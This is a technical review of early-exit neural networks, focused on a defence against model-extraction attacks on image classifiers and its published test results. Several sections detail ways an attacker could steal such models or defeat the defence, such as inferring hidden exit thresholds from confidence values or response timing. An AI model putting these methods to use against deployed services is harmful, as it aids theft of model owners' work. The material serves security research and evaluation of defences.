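A blurred or noisy photograph of a familiar class can change exit without being a sign of theft. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* reports tests on networks with six added exit heads, trained on clean CIFAR images together with the backbone. The test images had 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and snow. An ideal rule would stop at the first exit that gives the right class. These are the accuracies for a 56-layer network, compared with an ordinary network of the same type:

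| Test images | Ordinary network | First correct exit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 68.9% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 42.2% | 60.3% |

The ideal rule gets several attempts at each image, so some gain is guaranteed. Practical rules were only about one point more accurate than the last exit on corrupted images. They also trailed the ideal rule by about five points more on corrupted images than on clean ones.

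The practical rules fail in two ways. In "underthinking", an image stops before the first exit that would have classified it correctly. In "overthinking", it passes a correct exit and then stops at a wrong one. Corruption increased both. Stricter thresholds reduced underthinking but increased overthinking, so they didn't close the gap.

The main cause was poor calibration, which corruption made worse at every exit. Replacing confidence with nearest neighbours didn't solve this, because corrupted images often lay close to training images of one wrong class, so their neighbours shared the same wrong label. Training with AugMix, which blends distorted versions of each image and rewards consistent predictions, reduced both kinds of error. Adjusting the network's normalisation to the corrupted images raised accuracy by about ten points but hardly changed how well the rules chose an exit.

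*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) measures how corruption changes the stopping point. It uses two separate networks instead of exit heads. A small network answers if its confidence is at least 0.7, and otherwise a large one takes over. On clean CIFAR-10 images, 50.5% went to the large network. On sequences of gradually worsening images, the share fell to between 34% and 39%, while accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. The answers also changed less from one frame to the next, which could look like robustness to an operator without the correct labels.

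Heavy noise made confidence a poor guide to which CIFAR-10 images needed the large network, even though that network remained much more accurate than the small one at the mildest noise level (84% against 67%). On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both networks to less than 10% accuracy, so even perfect routing would not have helped.

More early stops would be a particular problem in Luan and colleagues' network, where the first exit is supposed to flag unfamiliar inputs. If corruption doubled the share of ID images leaving there, from 5.4% to 10.8%, and 1% of all inputs were OOD, only 4.9% of the images flagged at the first exit would be OOD. Corruption might affect this network's exit heads differently because they are also trained on OOD images, but the published exit distribution doesn't cover corrupted ID images.

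### Which depth separates best

Wang and colleagues based their layer-by-layer detectors on the idea that each OOD input has a layer where detection works best. Guglielmo and Masana estimated how much a detector could gain from knowing the best layer for each OOD dataset. They computed an energy score at every layer and used the test labels to choose the best hidden layer. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the chosen layers gave an average AUROC of 0.939 on 19 kinds of corruption, compared with 0.781 at the final output.

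For new classes the advantage was less consistent. Across three types of network and four ID datasets, the best hidden layer beat the final output in 10 of 12 comparisons on far-OOD data but only 6 of 12 on near-OOD data. Even these results are optimistic, because at some layers OOD images had lower energy than ID images, the reverse of the usual pattern, and Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction worked. Reordering the exits in Luan and colleagues' table after seeing the results has the same weakness. When Guglielmo and Masana combined the energies of all layers without this knowledge, average detection was worse than at the final output on both near-OOD and far-OOD data.

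Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found that the final layer was usually the best single layer in large pretrained vision models. They reused each model's final classifier or projection at the earlier layers, so their results may understate how well an exit head trained for those layers would perform. For some models, averaging the scores of selected layers worked better than using the final layer alone. For one version of CLIP, it lowered average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, although FPR95 rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on one scene dataset. The best combination of layers differed between ID datasets.

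Tuning the choice on sample OOD data doesn't reliably solve this. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) fitted weights for a network's four blocks, using one OOD dataset at a time. Shallow blocks got the most weight for one medical task, intermediate blocks for another and deep blocks for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD collections for ImageNet led to different weights. They therefore join the features from all depths into one long vector and model it using only ID data. This avoids choosing a depth but requires running the whole network for every input.

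In *When Less Compute Is More*, Zhou and Akoglu (2026) studied the choice of depth for pretrained outlier detectors that work on tables instead of images. Given context rows that are assumed to be mostly normal, these models score new rows as normal or unusual without further training. Zhou and Akoglu tested three such models with 10 or 12 layers on almost 1,500 real-world datasets. They passed each layer's output to the model's original prediction head and compared the AUROCs.

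The best layer varied by dataset. An oracle that picked the best layer for each dataset raised average AUROC by 4.7% to 7.3% relative to full depth, depending on the model. For OutFormer on OddBench, a benchmark of 690 datasets with anomalies such as system faults and malware, AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.802. The best single layer for the whole benchmark reached only 0.746, so almost all of the gain came from choosing separately for each dataset. Part of the gain may be luck, because the highest of ten noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value. But on clean synthetic data like that used to train OutFormer, the oracle gained only about 0.1%, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the real-world gain.

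Zhou and Akoglu attribute much of the gain to outliers hidden among the context rows. A faulty machine reading looks less unusual if the context contains a similar faulty reading, and deeper layers rely more on such close matches. When they added outliers to the context at roughly their natural rate, the oracle's gain rose to between 13% and 21%.

Their practical exit rule is a small network that they trained on more than 200,000 synthetic datasets with known outliers. After each layer of the model, it estimates the probability that each layer, including those not yet computed, is the best one to use. It stops when the probabilities for the computed layers add up to at least a set threshold, then returns the result from the most probable of those layers. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and, after layer 4, the probabilities for the first four layers are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.10. The rule stops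 because they add up to 0.75, and it returns the result from layer 3. An ordinary early-exit rule can't go back to an earlier layer.

The rule recovered these shares of the oracle's gain on data without added outliers:

| Model | OddBench | OvRBench | ADBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| ICLAD | 18% | 30% | 0% |
| TACTIC | 18% | 31% | 45% |

The trained rule also made the models up to 1.8 times as fast. A simpler rule, which stops when the entropy of the prediction falls below one threshold shared by all layers, did worse than full depth in all nine of these comparisons. It usually stopped after two or three layers, and none of the other thresholds tried made it match the trained rule. When OutFormer's context contained outliers at roughly their natural rate, the entropy rule beat full depth on all three benchmarks but still did worse than the trained rule.

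Zhou and Akoglu choose one exit for a whole dataset, while Luan and colleagues' network chooses one for each input. The oracle's gain therefore measures the value of scoring rows at the right depth, not how well the exit an input takes would predict whether the input is OOD.

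## The graded-threshold defence and the tests its authors ran

Luan and colleagues judge their network by the accuracy of the clones that attackers can train on its outputs, and they publish no detection scores for its exits. On CIFAR-10, a clone trained on soft labels reached 87.36% accuracy when the labels came from the undefended model and 53.91% when they came from the defended one. With hard labels, the drop was much smaller, from 84.67% to 76.51%. Changing the thresholds changed clone accuracy by only a few percentage points. They published no test of whether graded thresholds make an adaptive attack harder.

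### How a shallow answer spoils the clone's training data

The soft-label attack in these tests is DFME, which dates from 2021 and needs no real images. A generator network $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image $x = G(z)$. The attacker sends the image to the victim $V$ and trains the clone $C$ to lower

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(C(x)\,\|\,V(x)\big) = \sum_c C_c(x)\,\log\frac{C_c(x)}{V_c(x)}$$

which is zero when the clone's probabilities equal the victim's.

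A synthetic image has no true class, but the victim's response to it still gives the attacker some information about how the victim separates classes. Suppose the original classifier would give a furry shape 0.55 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.10 for ship. In the defended network, the first head instead gives 0.93 for ship, 0.04 for dog and 0.03 for cat, and the image exits there because 0.93 is above the threshold of 0.90. A clone that already matched the original classifier would now have a loss of 2.08, and training would push it towards calling furry shapes ships. Luan and colleagues reported that 55% of attack queries exited at this head.

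The generator suffers as well. It is supposed to find images on which the clone and the victim disagree, so the attacker needs to know how the victim's output changes when the image changes. The attacker cannot look inside the victim and has to estimate this from extra queries. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, give the estimate that a similar attack called MAZE uses:

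$$\hat\nabla L(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{L(x+\delta u_i) - L(x)}{\delta}\,u_i$$

Here $L$ is a loss computed from the victim's answer, each $u_i$ is a random direction and $\delta$ is a small step. With a step of 0.001, a change in the loss of 0.002 gives a slope of 2. If the first head's confidence is 0.901 on the image and 0.899 on the altered copy, the two answers come from different heads. If the loss jumps by 0.5 as a result, the estimated slope is 500. Luan and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but it could partly explain why their defence works so much better against soft-label attacks.

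The hard-label attack DFMS-HL starts with a GAN already trained on unrelated or synthetic data to produce image-like outputs. The attacker then alternates between training the clone and the generator, using only the victim's top class. Distorting the victim's probabilities therefore doesn't hinder the attack as long as the top class stays the same.

### Results with synthetic queries

Luan and colleagues ran each test five times and report the mean and standard deviation. The attacker could send 2 million queries for MNIST, 20 million for CIFAR-10, and 200 million each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The victim was a ResNet-34, except on MNIST, where it was a LeNet-5. For comparison they used four earlier defences. Three of these alter the output probabilities, and the fourth, MeCo, adds learned random noise to the input. MeCo was usually the strongest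 of the four in these tests:

| Task and access | Clone | No defence | MeCo | Early exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | ResNet-18 | 87.36% | 51.68% | 53.91% |
| CIFAR-10, soft | DenseNet121 | 73.89% | 61.38% | 47.21% |
| CIFAR-10, hard | ResNet-18 | 84.67% | 76.86% | 76.51% |
| CIFAR-10, hard | MobileNetV2 | 79.28% | 71.22% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-100, soft | ResNet-18 | 58.72% | 29.57% | 18.03% |
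| CIFAR-100, hard | ResNet-18 | 72.57% | 59.30% | 52.98% |
| MNIST, soft | LeNet-5 | 98.76% | 85.07% | 55.97% |
| ImageNet-100, soft | ResNet-18 | 35.89% | 23.29% | 10.21% |

The early-exit network clearly protects the model against the soft-label attack, but its advantage over earlier defences varies a lot. According to the abstract, clone accuracy is up to 12% lower than with the best earlier defence, but on MNIST the difference was 29 points. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 clone, the earlier defence MeCo did slightly better than the early-exit network.

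The standard error of a difference helps to judge such gaps. With five runs per setting and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{5}}$$

The standard deviations were 1.96 for MeCo and 2.30 for the early exits, which gives the difference a standard error of 1.35 points. MeCo's lead of 2.23 points is about 1.7 times that, so it could easily be chance. Luan and colleagues say that their defence beat all the others on CIFAR-10 at every query budget from 6 to 20 million. This conflicts with the ResNet-18 result at 20 million, unless the budget comparison used a different clone.

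The gap between soft and hard labels matters more for the model's security, because an attacker who sees all the probabilities can ignore everything except the top class and run the hard-label attack. Against the defended model, this would raise the ResNet-18 clone's accuracy from 53.91% to 76.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.03% to 52.98% on CIFAR-100. If the attacker can choose either method, the defence therefore lowers the best clone's accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on CIFAR-100. The attacker can switch without knowing the thresholds, or even that the model has early exits. MeCo has the same weakness on CIFAR-10.

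### Attackers with real images

In data-based extraction, the attacker sends real images. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have images from the victim's domain and attackers who have to use images from another domain.

Luan and colleagues tested the second case with Caltech256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. The attacker sent 23,000 randomly chosen photographs to a classifier for 200 bird species and 10,000 to one for 200 ImageNet classes. These are the results for one clone in each case:

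| Victim's task | Access | No defence | Best earlier defence | Early exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Soft | 55.49% | 24.32% | 15.32% |
| Birds | Hard | 31.29% | 29.42% | 16.01% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Soft | 73.35% | 65.32% | 56.03% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Hard | 63.57% | 63.09% | 48.95% |

With hard labels, the earlier defences had almost no effect, but the early exits roughly halved the bird clone's accuracy. This is probably the strongest result for the defence, because discarding the probabilities no longer helps the attacker much. Protection was weaker on ImageNet, perhaps because photographs of everyday objects resemble many of its classes and so are harder for the exit heads to detect as unfamiliar. The ImageNet figures also come from the network trained on indoor scenes, which did slightly better than the one trained on GAN images.

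Choosing queries more cleverly made little difference. ActiveThief, an attack that picks the photographs on which the current clone's predictions are least certain, raised the undefended bird clone's score from 55.49% to 57.85% and the defended clone's from 15.32% to 17.01%.

For an attacker with in-distribution images, Luan and colleagues used an attack known as JBDA, short for Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The attacker starts with a small set of images, gets the victim's answers and trains a first clone. The attacker then shifts each image slightly in a direction that changes the clone's output, sends the altered images to the victim, and trains the clone again on the larger set. With a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 as the victim, the clones reached these accuracies:

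| Defence | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.63% | 49.88% |
| P-poison | 42.54% | 48.51% |
| GRAD | 43.31% | 48.75% |
| MeCo | 50.02% | 48.24% |
| Early exits | 40.60% | 44.20% |

The early exits still came first, although their 1.9-point lead over P-poison with soft labels has a standard error of 1.1. The defence is supposed to answer ID images properly, but it may work here because the altered images look partly OOD to the heads. Another possible reason is that the training loss favours spread-out probabilities for ID images at every head except the last, so an answer from one of those heads may have the right top class but give the attacker little information about the other classes. The larger drop with soft labels (16 points, against 6 with hard labels) fits the second explanation, but Luan and colleagues don't report which exits the JBDA queries took.

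### Accuracy, speed and the theft of the architecture

On average, the defence lowered accuracy for honest users by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and one point on the bird images. On CIFAR-100, the victim's accuracy rose from 76.71% to 78.73%. The backbone is frozen, so this gain must come from images that an exit head classifies correctly and the original classifier gets wrong. Kaya and colleagues found the same effect when they studied overthinking.

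The defended network is also faster than the original. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, it took 6.4 seconds for ID inputs and 5.4 for OOD inputs, while the original took 10.1 seconds. P-poison took 382 seconds because it has to compute a harmful change to each answer.

Luan and colleagues also argue that early exits hide a network's architecture from attackers. They tested this with a 2024 attack that estimates how many numbers a network passes to its last layer. If it passes $h$ numbers, its outputs for many images vary in at most $h$ independent directions, which an attacker can count from the outputs alone. Luan and colleagues built five exit heads, each with between 80 and 160 such numbers, and queried the network with 300 images. The attack returned 137, which matches none of the heads.

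This is weak evidence of protection. The attacked model was a ViT-Large, a transformer that normally passes 1,024 numbers to its last layer. It had only 200 output classes, so its outputs could vary in at most 200 directions, and the attack would have failed on the undefended model too. Luan and colleagues give no result for the undefended model.

### The comparison of thresholds

Luan and colleagues argue for graded thresholds on two grounds: an attacker must guess every value at once, and the ID and OOD exit distributions move further apart. Their evidence is a comparison of four settings on CIFAR-10, using the soft-label attack and a ResNet-18 clone. The last two columns follow from their means and standard deviations:

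| Thresholds | Clone accuracy | Standard deviation | Gap to graded | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 at every exit | 58.62% | 1.25 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.91 at every exit | 57.31% | 2.12 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 at every exit | 56.53% | 2.19 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 | 53.91% | 2.30 | – | – |

The graded setting performed best. Its advantage over a uniform threshold of 0.90 is four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But an operator who wants the best protection would compare it with the best uniform setting, and that gap is 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 5.9 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage or a fairly large one.

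Five runs are too few to settle this. If the true gap were 2.6 points, an experiment of this size would detect it at the usual 5% significance level only a little more than a third of the time. About 12 runs per setting would raise the chance to nearly 80%. A laboratory could manage that, but it would take some effort, since each run involves 20 million queries and a new clone.

The comparison of entropy weights also used the graded thresholds, and there the clone reached 52.88%, with a standard deviation of 3.20. If those were five separate runs, pooling them with the other graded runs widens the gap between the graded setting and a uniform 0.95 to 3.1 points and lowers its standard error to 1.3. The difference is then more likely to be real, and the 53.91% is less likely to have been a lucky average, which would have made the graded thresholds look too good in all three comparisons.

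Even a real difference would not show that the grading caused it. The graded thresholds average 0.93, and Luan and colleagues did not test a uniform 0.93. Clone accuracy fell as the uniform threshold rose, and linear interpolation between the results for 0.91 and 0.95 puts a uniform 0.93 at about 56.9%. That would still leave the graded setting 3 points ahead, but the results are too noisy to be confident that clone accuracy changes linearly between two settings. They also did not test the reversed order of 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90. It has the same average and is just as uneven, so testing it would separate the effect of having different thresholds from the effect of a low threshold at the first exit.

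The direction of the results is also puzzling. For a given image and set of heads, raising a threshold either leaves the exit unchanged or moves it deeper. None of the graded thresholds is below 0.90, so every query would exit at least as deep as with a uniform 0.90. If answers from shallow exits spoil the clone's training data, the uniform 0.90 should have given the best protection, but it gave the worst. A uniform 0.95 also sends queries deeper, and the clone was again less accurate than with a uniform 0.90, by 2.1 points with a standard error of 1.1.

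The graded setting and the uniform 0.90 setting both use a threshold of 0.90 at the first exit, so the same images would stop there. The difference in their results must come from the later exits or from the attacker's generator, which keeps learning from the answers and may produce different images under each setting. Perhaps the fourth head's answers are less useful to attackers than those from the second and third. Luan and colleagues could check this by recording the exits under each setting and training a separate clone on the answers from each head.

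The comparison doesn't test their argument about guessing the thresholds, because the attacker used the ordinary DFME attack and didn't try to learn or use any threshold. It also doesn't test the claim about exit distributions, since it covers only clone and victim accuracy. Luan and colleagues conclude that the choice of thresholds does not affect the defence much. That is a reasonable reading of the figures, but it gives little support to the idea that grading the thresholds is an important part of the defence.

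### The two adaptive attacks

Luan and colleagues tested two attacks in which the attacker knows about the defence. Both start from the soft-label attack on CIFAR-10. In the Adaptive Entropy Attack, the attacker knows the early-exit design and the training loss, and adds the same entropy term to the clone's loss. In the EE Adaptive Entropy Attack, the clone also has the same early-exit architecture as the victim.

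| Attack | Defence | Clone accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 87.36% | 0.78 |
| Original | Graded thresholds | 53.91% | 2.30 |
| Adaptive entropy | Graded thresholds | 57.62% | 2.24 |
| Adaptive entropy with early exits | Graded thresholds | 59.07% | 2.03 |

The two attacks gained 3.7 and 5.2 points over the original attack, each with a standard error of 1.4, so knowing the design seems to help the attacker somewhat. The better of the two clones was still 28 points less accurate than a clone trained on the undefended model, so the defence as a whole remained effective against both attacks.

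However, it isn't clear why an attacker would expect either method to work well. The defence works by returning misleading answers, and copying the victim's loss doesn't help the attacker identify or correct them. The entropy term contains no information about what the original classifier would have predicted. A clone with early exits can imitate the victim's exits more closely, but that includes the exits that give misleading answers.

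One weak point of the defence is that the network gives its undefended answer to any query that passes all four heads. An attacker could look for such queries, or try to recognise answers from the shallow heads and leave them out of the clone's training data. Switching to the hard-label attack is even simpler, and in the published results it gains 23 points on CIFAR-10, far more than either adaptive attack. Luan and colleagues did not combine hard labels with any knowledge of the defence.

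Neither adaptive attack uses or estimates the thresholds, and both work the same way whether the victim has one threshold or four. Luan and colleagues ran both attacks only against the graded setting. If the same attacks had reached 65% against a uniform threshold of 0.95, that would have been some evidence that grading helps against an informed attacker, whereas if the clones had also reached 59% against the uniform threshold, that would have been evidence that it doesn't. Without those runs, the results support the early-exit defence in general but leave the claim about graded thresholds untested.

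### Later work on the defence

Luan and colleagues link to a public code repository on their conference poster, so other researchers can try to repeat the tests. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or an attack designed for this defence.

A comparison from June 2025 could easily pass for a replication. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, propose a defence that averages the outputs of three different networks, partly because they object to treating attack queries as OOD. They compare it with the early-exit network and with ACT, another recent defence. These are the results for ResNet-18 clones:

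| Defence | CIFAR-10, soft | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-100, soft | CIFAR-100, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% | 58.72% | 72.57% |
| MeCo | 51.68% | 76.86% | 29.57% | 59.30% |
| ACT | 46.57% | 73.93% | 23.95% | 55.38% |
| Early exits | 53.91% | 76.51% | 18.03% | 52.98% |
| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 15.28% | 55.82% |

Cheng and colleagues write that they repeated each experiment five times. But for the early-exit network, all twelve clone accuracies in their table, and all twelve standard deviations, match those of Luan and colleagues to the second decimal place. Independent runs could not produce this agreement when the results typically vary by one to three points. The figures for the undefended model and for MeCo also match exactly. Reusing published results is common in such comparisons, but it means the table adds no new evidence about how well the early exits work.

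The two papers also report different query budgets. Cheng and colleagues give hard-label budgets of 8 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 10 million for CIFAR-100, while Luan and colleagues list 20 million and 200 million for their data-free attacks without separating the two kinds of access. At least one paper's account of the hard-label attacks must be incomplete or wrong. The 2025 comparison also includes a figure that may be new, 98.78% accuracy for the early-exit network on MNIST, a dataset that Luan and colleagues left out of their table of victim accuracy.

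If the copied figures are right, two other defences protect CIFAR-10 better than the early exits do when the clone is a ResNet-18. The early exits still have the best hard-label result on CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues did not vary the thresholds or run the adaptive attacks.

Surveys of the field have added little. Zhao and colleagues' August 2025 survey doesn't discuss the defence. Wang and Luan (2026), who were also the two lead authors on the original defence, mention it in a single clause of *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, as an example of a change to the architecture, and report no new test of it. They recommend that future evaluations include at least one adaptive attacker who knows the defence, and report robustness to such attackers alongside accuracy and the amount of computation used. By that standard, the two entropy attacks are a start, but they don't cover the part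 of the defence that the graded thresholds are meant to strengthen.

Attacks have since improved. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) introduces MetaDFME, which produced a clone 2.32 times as accurate on CIFAR-100 as the 2021 DFME attack did, with far fewer queries. Wang and Luan's E³ gets results comparable to those of conventional GAN-based attacks with about 0.5% of the queries, which would reduce 20 million queries to about 100,000. These attacks may fail against the early exits as DFME did, since they also rely on the victim model's outputs. But nobody has published results for them against this defence, and its largest reductions in clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from tests against DFME, which newer methods have clearly overtaken.

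## Whether an attacker can discover the thresholds

An attacker who can tell which exit answered a query can work on each threshold separately, and with soft-label access the answers contain most of the information needed. Luan and colleagues' claim that graded thresholds are hard to predict assumes that the attacker has to get all four right at once. That would be hard to do by blind guessing. They search for their thresholds between 0.85 and 1, so if each is a multiple of 0.01, it has 16 possible values, and the four have 65,536 combinations.

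### Reading a threshold from the answers

With soft labels, the attacker sees the confidence at which an image left an exit head, which is never below that head's threshold. If the lowest value among the second exit's answers is 0.9203, the second threshold can't be higher than 0.9203. More answers tighten this bound. If confidences are spread evenly between the threshold $r$ and 1, the expected gap between the threshold and the lowest of $n$ answers is

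$$\frac{1-r}{n+1}$$

With a threshold of 0.90 and a thousand answers, the gap is about 0.0001.

In practice, few confidences may fall near the threshold, because the training loss pushes the shallow heads towards high confidence on OOD images. If only 1% of the first exit's answers are spread evenly between 0.90 and 0.99 and the rest are higher, a thousand answers include about ten in that range, and the expected gap grows to about 0.008. The attacker would need 100,000 answers to bring it back to 0.0001, which is a small fraction of the 20 million queries allowed in the CIFAR-10 tests.

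Some exits also produce outputs much less often than others. Based on the exit distribution Luan and colleagues published for attack queries, an attacker would need about 1,800 queries to collect a thousand outputs from the first exit, but 119,000 to collect a thousand from the second. A few in-distribution (ID) photographs would make the second exit much easier to sample, because a third of ID inputs leave there.

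The attacker can also search for a threshold directly by blending an image that leaves at the first exit with one that leaves later, in different proportions. At some proportion, the blend stops leaving at the first exit. Because the head's confidence changes continuously with the blend, it equals the threshold at that point. A binary search can locate the point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images in ten queries.

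Both methods require the attacker to tell the exits apart. If the thresholds are 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, for example, the lowest confidence among all the heads' answers reveals only the first threshold. The attacker also has to exclude answers from the original final classifier, which has no threshold. It may return a confidence of 0.40, and a single such answer grouped with a head's answers would make the bound on that head's threshold useless.

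Even without knowing the exits, an attacker can look for sudden jumps in how often each confidence occurs. Below 0.90, every answer comes from the final classifier. At 0.90 the first head's answers appear, at 0.92 the second head's, and so on. The table combines the published exit distribution with the default thresholds, assumes that each head's confidences are spread evenly, and leaves out the final classifier:

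| Confidence | Share of OOD queries per 0.01 | Share of ID queries per 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.94 to 0.96 | 7.1% | 13.6% |
| 0.96 to 1 | 13.7% | 15.2% |

With OOD queries, the jumps at 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 are easy to see, but the jump at 0.92 would be indistinguishable from sampling noise even after 100,000 queries. That jump is one of the clearest with ID queries. Real confidences won't be spread evenly, so the jumps would appear on a sloping curve, but a cut-off still produces a sharp edge that a smooth distribution would not have.

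### Telling the exits apart by time

An attacker can use response time to work out which exit an input took, because a deeper exit runs more layers and takes longer. Luan and colleagues write that an attacker cannot determine this, but the speed advantage they report for their network comes from the same differences in response time.

*Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) describes a simple way to work out which exit an image took from the response time. The paper is mainly about a privacy attack that uses the exit as one clue to try to determine whether an image was in the training data. The attacker sends many images, records the response times and draws a smooth curve of how common each time is. The curve has one peak per exit, so the number of peaks gives the number of exits, and the low points between peaks separate the times for each exit. In tests on four types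 of image network with two to six exits, the method identified the exit almost perfectly when each network had a graphics processor to itself. When four networks shared each processor, accuracy ranged from 71% to 99.7%.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, measured the same leak on recent hardware. In their attack, a cloud company supplies a manipulated early-exit network but can't see its customers' images or the network's answers. The company trains the network so that, for example, photographs of people in a certain group tend to leave at a chosen exit, then infers the exit from the response time. With six exits, this inference was 99.2% to 99.6% accurate on a graphics processor and at least 99.8% accurate in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides data from the company running the machine. The smallest difference between neighbouring exits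 was 0.26 milliseconds on the graphics processor and 1.04 in the enclave.

That company measures times on its own machines, while someone copying a model usually has to measure them over the internet. Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, tried to guess the class of another customer's image from the response time, both on a local network and over about 700 miles of public internet between a client in New Jersey and a server in South Carolina. For one network that classified skin moles as benign or malignant, the most revealing cluster of times in each setting contained just under a quarter of the images. Within that cluster, they could guess the class correctly 95% of the time on the local network and 86% over the internet, compared with 50% by chance. Ordinary networks that always run every layer leaked almost nothing in the local tests.

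Someone copying a model has an easier task in one respect, since they can send the same image many times and average the results. If response times vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and two exits differ by $\Delta$, *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* gives the number of repeats needed to tell two average times apart at the usual 5% significance level:

$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

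Round-trip times in Akinsanya and Brennan's internet test had a standard deviation of 1.1 milliseconds. Using this figure and the smallest gap that Tian and colleagues found on a graphics processor gives 138 repeats. Assigning an image to one of two neighbouring exits with 99.8% accuracy would take about 600 repeats, if the delays are independent and follow a bell curve. Timing 4,000 images this way would use 2.4 million queries, or 12% of the CIFAR-10 budget. The attacker could avoid most of these queries by sending every image once and repeating only those with the lowest confidence, since the others have little effect on the bound.

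Assigning a few answers to the wrong exit can ruin an estimate based on the lowest confidence. Suppose two of the thousand answers assigned to the third exit came from the second, and one of them has a confidence of 0.921. The attacker would put the third threshold at 0.921 or below, although the true value is 0.94. Ignoring the lowest 1% of the answers avoids this, and gives an estimate of about 0.9406 if the confidences are spread evenly.

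The fourth exit's threshold is harder to find in the CIFAR-10 network. Its head comes after the last group of layers, so an image that fails the threshold needs only the small original classifier to finish, and the two response times would be almost the same. Akinsanya and Brennan note that their clustering tends to merge exits with similar times, and the clusters in their tests did not always match the exits one to one. But the attacker doesn't need to separate the fourth exit from the final classifier completely. The fourth head's answers all lie at or above 0.96, so the number of answers in the combined group should jump at that value. The jump should be easy to find because, in the published exit distribution, three times as many attack queries leave at the fourth exit as at the final classifier.

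How well a timing attack works also depends on how the operator runs the service. Akinsanya and Brennan assumed that the server handles each query on its own. If it processes queries in groups and returns all the answers together, the response times reveal much less. Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) also point out in *FedLeaks* that not every network of this general kind is vulnerable to timing attacks.

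An attacker can sometimes tell from wireless traffic, as well as from timing, whether an input exited early. Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann (2023), in *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks*, studied networks whose first layers run on a small sensor and whose remaining layers run on a server. The sensor contacts the server only when an input does not exit early, so anyone who can detect the traffic knows which inputs did, even if the messages are encrypted. This leak doesn't exist when the whole network runs on one server, as it would behind an ordinary public interface.

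### Copying the exits as well as the classifier

*A Model Stealing Attack Against Multi-Exit Networks* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes the published attack closest to what stealing thresholds would require. The attack's goal is a copy that is accurate and as fast as the original, which requires the copy to exit early on the right images. The attacker knows nothing about the victim network's structure and queries it with Tiny ImageNet photographs, which are unrelated to its task. The victims were Kaya and colleagues' networks, each trained on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, house numbers or pictures of clothing.

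The attack first works out the exit of every query from its response time, using the same clustering method. This was at least 99.8% accurate in all twelve combinations of network and dataset, although Li and colleagues don't describe the network conditions. The attacker then spaces the same number of exit heads evenly along the copy and trains all of them to reproduce the victim's probabilities. For an image that left the victim at exit $i$, a second loss encourages the copy to stop at the same place:

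$$\max(0,\ 0.95 - c_i) + \sum_{j<i} \max(0,\ c_j - 0.90)$$

Here $c_j$ is the copy's confidence at exit $j$. Suppose an image left the victim at the third exit, and the copy's first three confidences are 0.93, 0.70 and 0.85. The loss is 0.03 because the first confidence is above 0.90, plus 0.10 because the third is below 0.95. The attacker chooses 0.90 and 0.95 independently of the victim's thresholds. Li and colleagues found that changing the two values made little difference.

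Finally, the attacker chooses the copy's thresholds so that as many query images as possible leave it at the same exit where they left the victim. Suppose four images left the victim at the first exit, and the copy gives them confidences of 0.97, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.87 there. Three others continued past that exit in the victim, and the copy gives them 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.85 sorts six of the seven correctly, and no threshold does better. The victim's own threshold might be 0.90 or 0.95, because its head gives the same images different confidences. The search therefore finds thresholds that work on the copy but doesn't recover the victim's.

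The copies agreed with the victims' outputs on 52% to 72% of the query images, compared with 13% to 42% for copies made by three earlier attacks. The measure seems to include the exit as well as the answer, since some of the earlier copies were almost as accurate as the victim despite agreeing with it on less than a third of the images. The new copies needed 0.98 to 1.28 times the victim's computation, and the earlier ones 1.28 to 1.80 times. Changing the number of exits from three to six barely changed the results. This is some evidence against the idea that more thresholds make an early-exit network harder to copy, although the victims may have used the same threshold at every exit, as in Kaya and colleagues' design.

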